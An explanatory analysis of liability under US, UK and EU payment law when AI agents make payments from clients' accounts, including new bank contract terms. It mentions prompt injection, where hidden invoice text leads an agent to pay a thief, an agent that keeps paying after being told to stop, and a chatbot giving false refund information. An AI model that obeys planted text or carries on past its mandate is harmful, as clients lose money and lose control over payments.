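The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) define an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the client starts without actual authority and that brings the client no benefit. But if the client gave a person the means of access, such as a password, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the client tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, this holds even if the person exceeds what the client allowed. For example, a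 client who lends a friend a debit card to withdraw $50 bears the whole loss if the friend withdraws $300.

On a strict reading, an AI agent is in the same position as the friend. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* takes this view and concludes that a client whose agent does something wrong is highly unlikely to get a refund. Quick and colleagues report that many people in the payments industry would also treat a simple failure by an outside agent as they would a human agent's error. The client and the agent's provider would then have to settle the loss between them.

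That reading is too broad if a thief was involved. In an example from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a client shares account details with a company, and a hacker steals them from the company's computers and uses them to make a payment. The bureau treats the payment as unauthorised, even though the client chose to share the details. A bank can't increase the client's liability because the client was careless, and a contract can't take away the client's rights under the Act.

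Prompt injection falls between these cases. The thief never has the password, and the agent sends the money using access that the client gave it. The bank can argue that the agent exceeded its authority, which would leave the client with the loss. The client can reply that the thief, who had no authority, started the payment by deceiving the agent. It is also unclear how Regulation E's exclusion for a "person" with access applies, because the word covers people and organisations, and an agent is neither. The company that runs the agent could be the person, but if the agent runs on the client's own computer, there may be no such company.

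The table applies these rules to a client who gave an agent access to a personal account.

| What happened | Must the bank refund the client? |
|---|---|
| A hacker stole the password from the agent's provider and made a payment | Probably, apart from the client's share under the time limits |
| Hidden text on an invoice led the agent to pay a thief | Disputed |
| The agent mistook a quotation for a bill | Probably not |
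| The agent kept paying after the client told the bank to stop accepting its orders | Probably |
| The provider programmed an extra charge | Probably not, though the client has a strong claim against the provider |

The bureau wrote its guidance before agents like these were common, and guidance does not bind courts as a regulation can. In *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, Hill (2026) reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

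The provider may also have duties under Regulation E. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the rules cover a company that doesn't hold the client's account if the company issues a means of access to the account and agrees to provide electronic transfers. If the example firm gives clients a login for ordering payments, it may have to investigate and correct errors itself.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers cryptocurrency, because the Act does not define "funds". Quick and colleagues note that the 2025 US stablecoin law did not settle whether the Act applies to stablecoin payments.

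### The banks' new terms for AI agents

Several American banks changed their contracts in autumn 2026, around the time they restricted outside agents. Under terms Citi added in November, the bank treats everything an outside agent does with a customer's login as authorised by the customer. The customer is responsible for the agent's errors and for actions that exceed its authority, except where the law provides otherwise. The terms do not apply to AI tools Citi provides.

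If a customer gives an agent a login that later leaks to someone else, Citi goes further and treats that person's actions as authorised too, and accepts no duty to investigate them. For personal accounts, this appears to conflict with the consumer bureau's guidance on hacked companies and with a bank's duty to investigate reported errors. Customers cannot sign away their rights under the Act, so they should report such a theft even if the contract seems to rule out a refund.

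Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a summary of terms that took effect on 24 November, states that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you" and that the bank can block such tools. According to the National Law Review, the full clause is stricter, and the bank treats as authorised every transaction an agent starts.

Wells Fargo also expects customers to cancel an agent's authority in time, keep proof that they did so and show it on request, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. Customers remain responsible until the bank has been told. A bank spokesperson said that customers can cancel an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove that they had told the agent to stop, but it carried on.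 A client can reduce this risk by notifying the bank directly and changing the password, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on it following instructions.

The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had appointed to use their accounts, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. The bank has now applied similar terms to software, which can make many more payments than a person could before the customer notices.

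JPMorgan Chase has comparable terms that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that PNC and Citizens have made similar changes. The National Law Review suggests that banks exempt any access method they offer specifically for agents and give it separate terms. A client should therefore ask which terms apply before connecting an agent through a token.

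### British and European rules

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day in most cases. The client must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months of it being made. The client may have to bear up to £35 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with their security details. The bank must prove that the client authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the right password may not be enough.

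A provider whose agent starts payments from accounts at other banks will often need a licence as a payment initiation service. If such a service is involved in an unauthorised payment, the client's bank still refunds the client first, so the client doesn't have to work out which company's software failed. The bank then claims the money from the service if the service was at fault. A client who gives a password to an unlicensed agent is in a weaker position, because the bank can argue that this was grossly negligent.

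These rules do not settle whether telling an agent to "pay my bills" counts as consent to every payment it then makes. If the client did consent, the payment is authorised even if it was a bad idea. The bank is also not liable for sending money to the wrong person if it used the account number it received, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

The UK has a separate scheme for people tricked by fraudsters into sending a payment. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims up to £85,000 for domestic bank transfers, minus an excess of up to £100, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The scheme is designed for fraud that deceives a person, so it is unclear whether it would cover a forged invoice that deceived only the agent.

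The EU's current rules, under the second Payment Services Directive, resemble the British ones for unauthorised payments and limit the client's share of the loss to €50. They give no general right to reimbursement to people tricked into authorising a payment. In November 2025, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on new rules that would add refunds for customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. The directive's rules continue to apply until the transition period for the new rules ends.

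### Why the provider remains responsible for its software

If the example firm manages clients' investments for a fee in the United States, it is probably an investment adviser. Federal law requires investment advisers to act in their clients' best interest, which includes taking reasonable care and disclosing conflicts of interest. This fiduciary duty belongs to the firm, which accepted the client's money and chose the software. SEC staff told automated advisers in 2017 that they have the same duty as other advisers.

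Past cases support this. The SEC penalised Schwab's subsidiaries over software-managed portfolios, and Wells Fargo's advisory firms over fees that a billing system calculated from the wrong rates. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot made a false statement about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling concerned a small claim and does not bind American courts, but its reasoning would fit an agent that invents a fee.

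Brokers have a similar duty when they recommend investments to ordinary customers. A broker that only carries out orders from an outside agent has not recommended anything, so it has much less responsibility for the agent's choices. A broker would find it harder to make that argument about an agent it offers and runs itself.

The duty of care requires the provider to act reasonably, but not to prevent every loss. If a forged invoice gets past well-designed checks, the provider may be able to show that it met this duty, with its monitoring records as the main evidence. That defence would not apply to a fee that the contract does not allow, because the client can claim the money back under the contract without proving carelessness.

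The SEC can penalise an adviser for negligence under one of the main anti-fraud provisions, without proving that anyone intended to cheat. But clients generally cannot sue for damages under that law, following a 1979 Supreme Court decision, so they usually have to rely on their contract, state law or arbitration.

The provider may struggle to pass the loss on to the company that built the model. Quick and colleagues note that some software developers disclaim liability in their licences, and that it is unclear how liability is divided between model developers and the companies that build on their models. If the provider cannot pay, the client may bear the loss. Deposit insurance would not cover an agent's improper payment, because it applies when a bank fails.

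### Rules still under discussion

According to the National Law Review, American regulators have indicated that the law may need to clarify who has authorised a payment by an agent and who is liable for it. The consumer bureau's pending revision of its data-sharing rule concerns access to account data, so it would not by itself decide who pays for a mistaken transfer.

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, has published a paper on possible gaps in how the Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies to agents, but it does not call for immediate new regulation. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America is working on its own procedures for deciding who is liable when an AI agent authorises a payment. Until the law is clearer, a client's best protection is a written promise from the provider, agreed before the agent gets access,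 to repay within a fixed number of days any payment outside the mandate.
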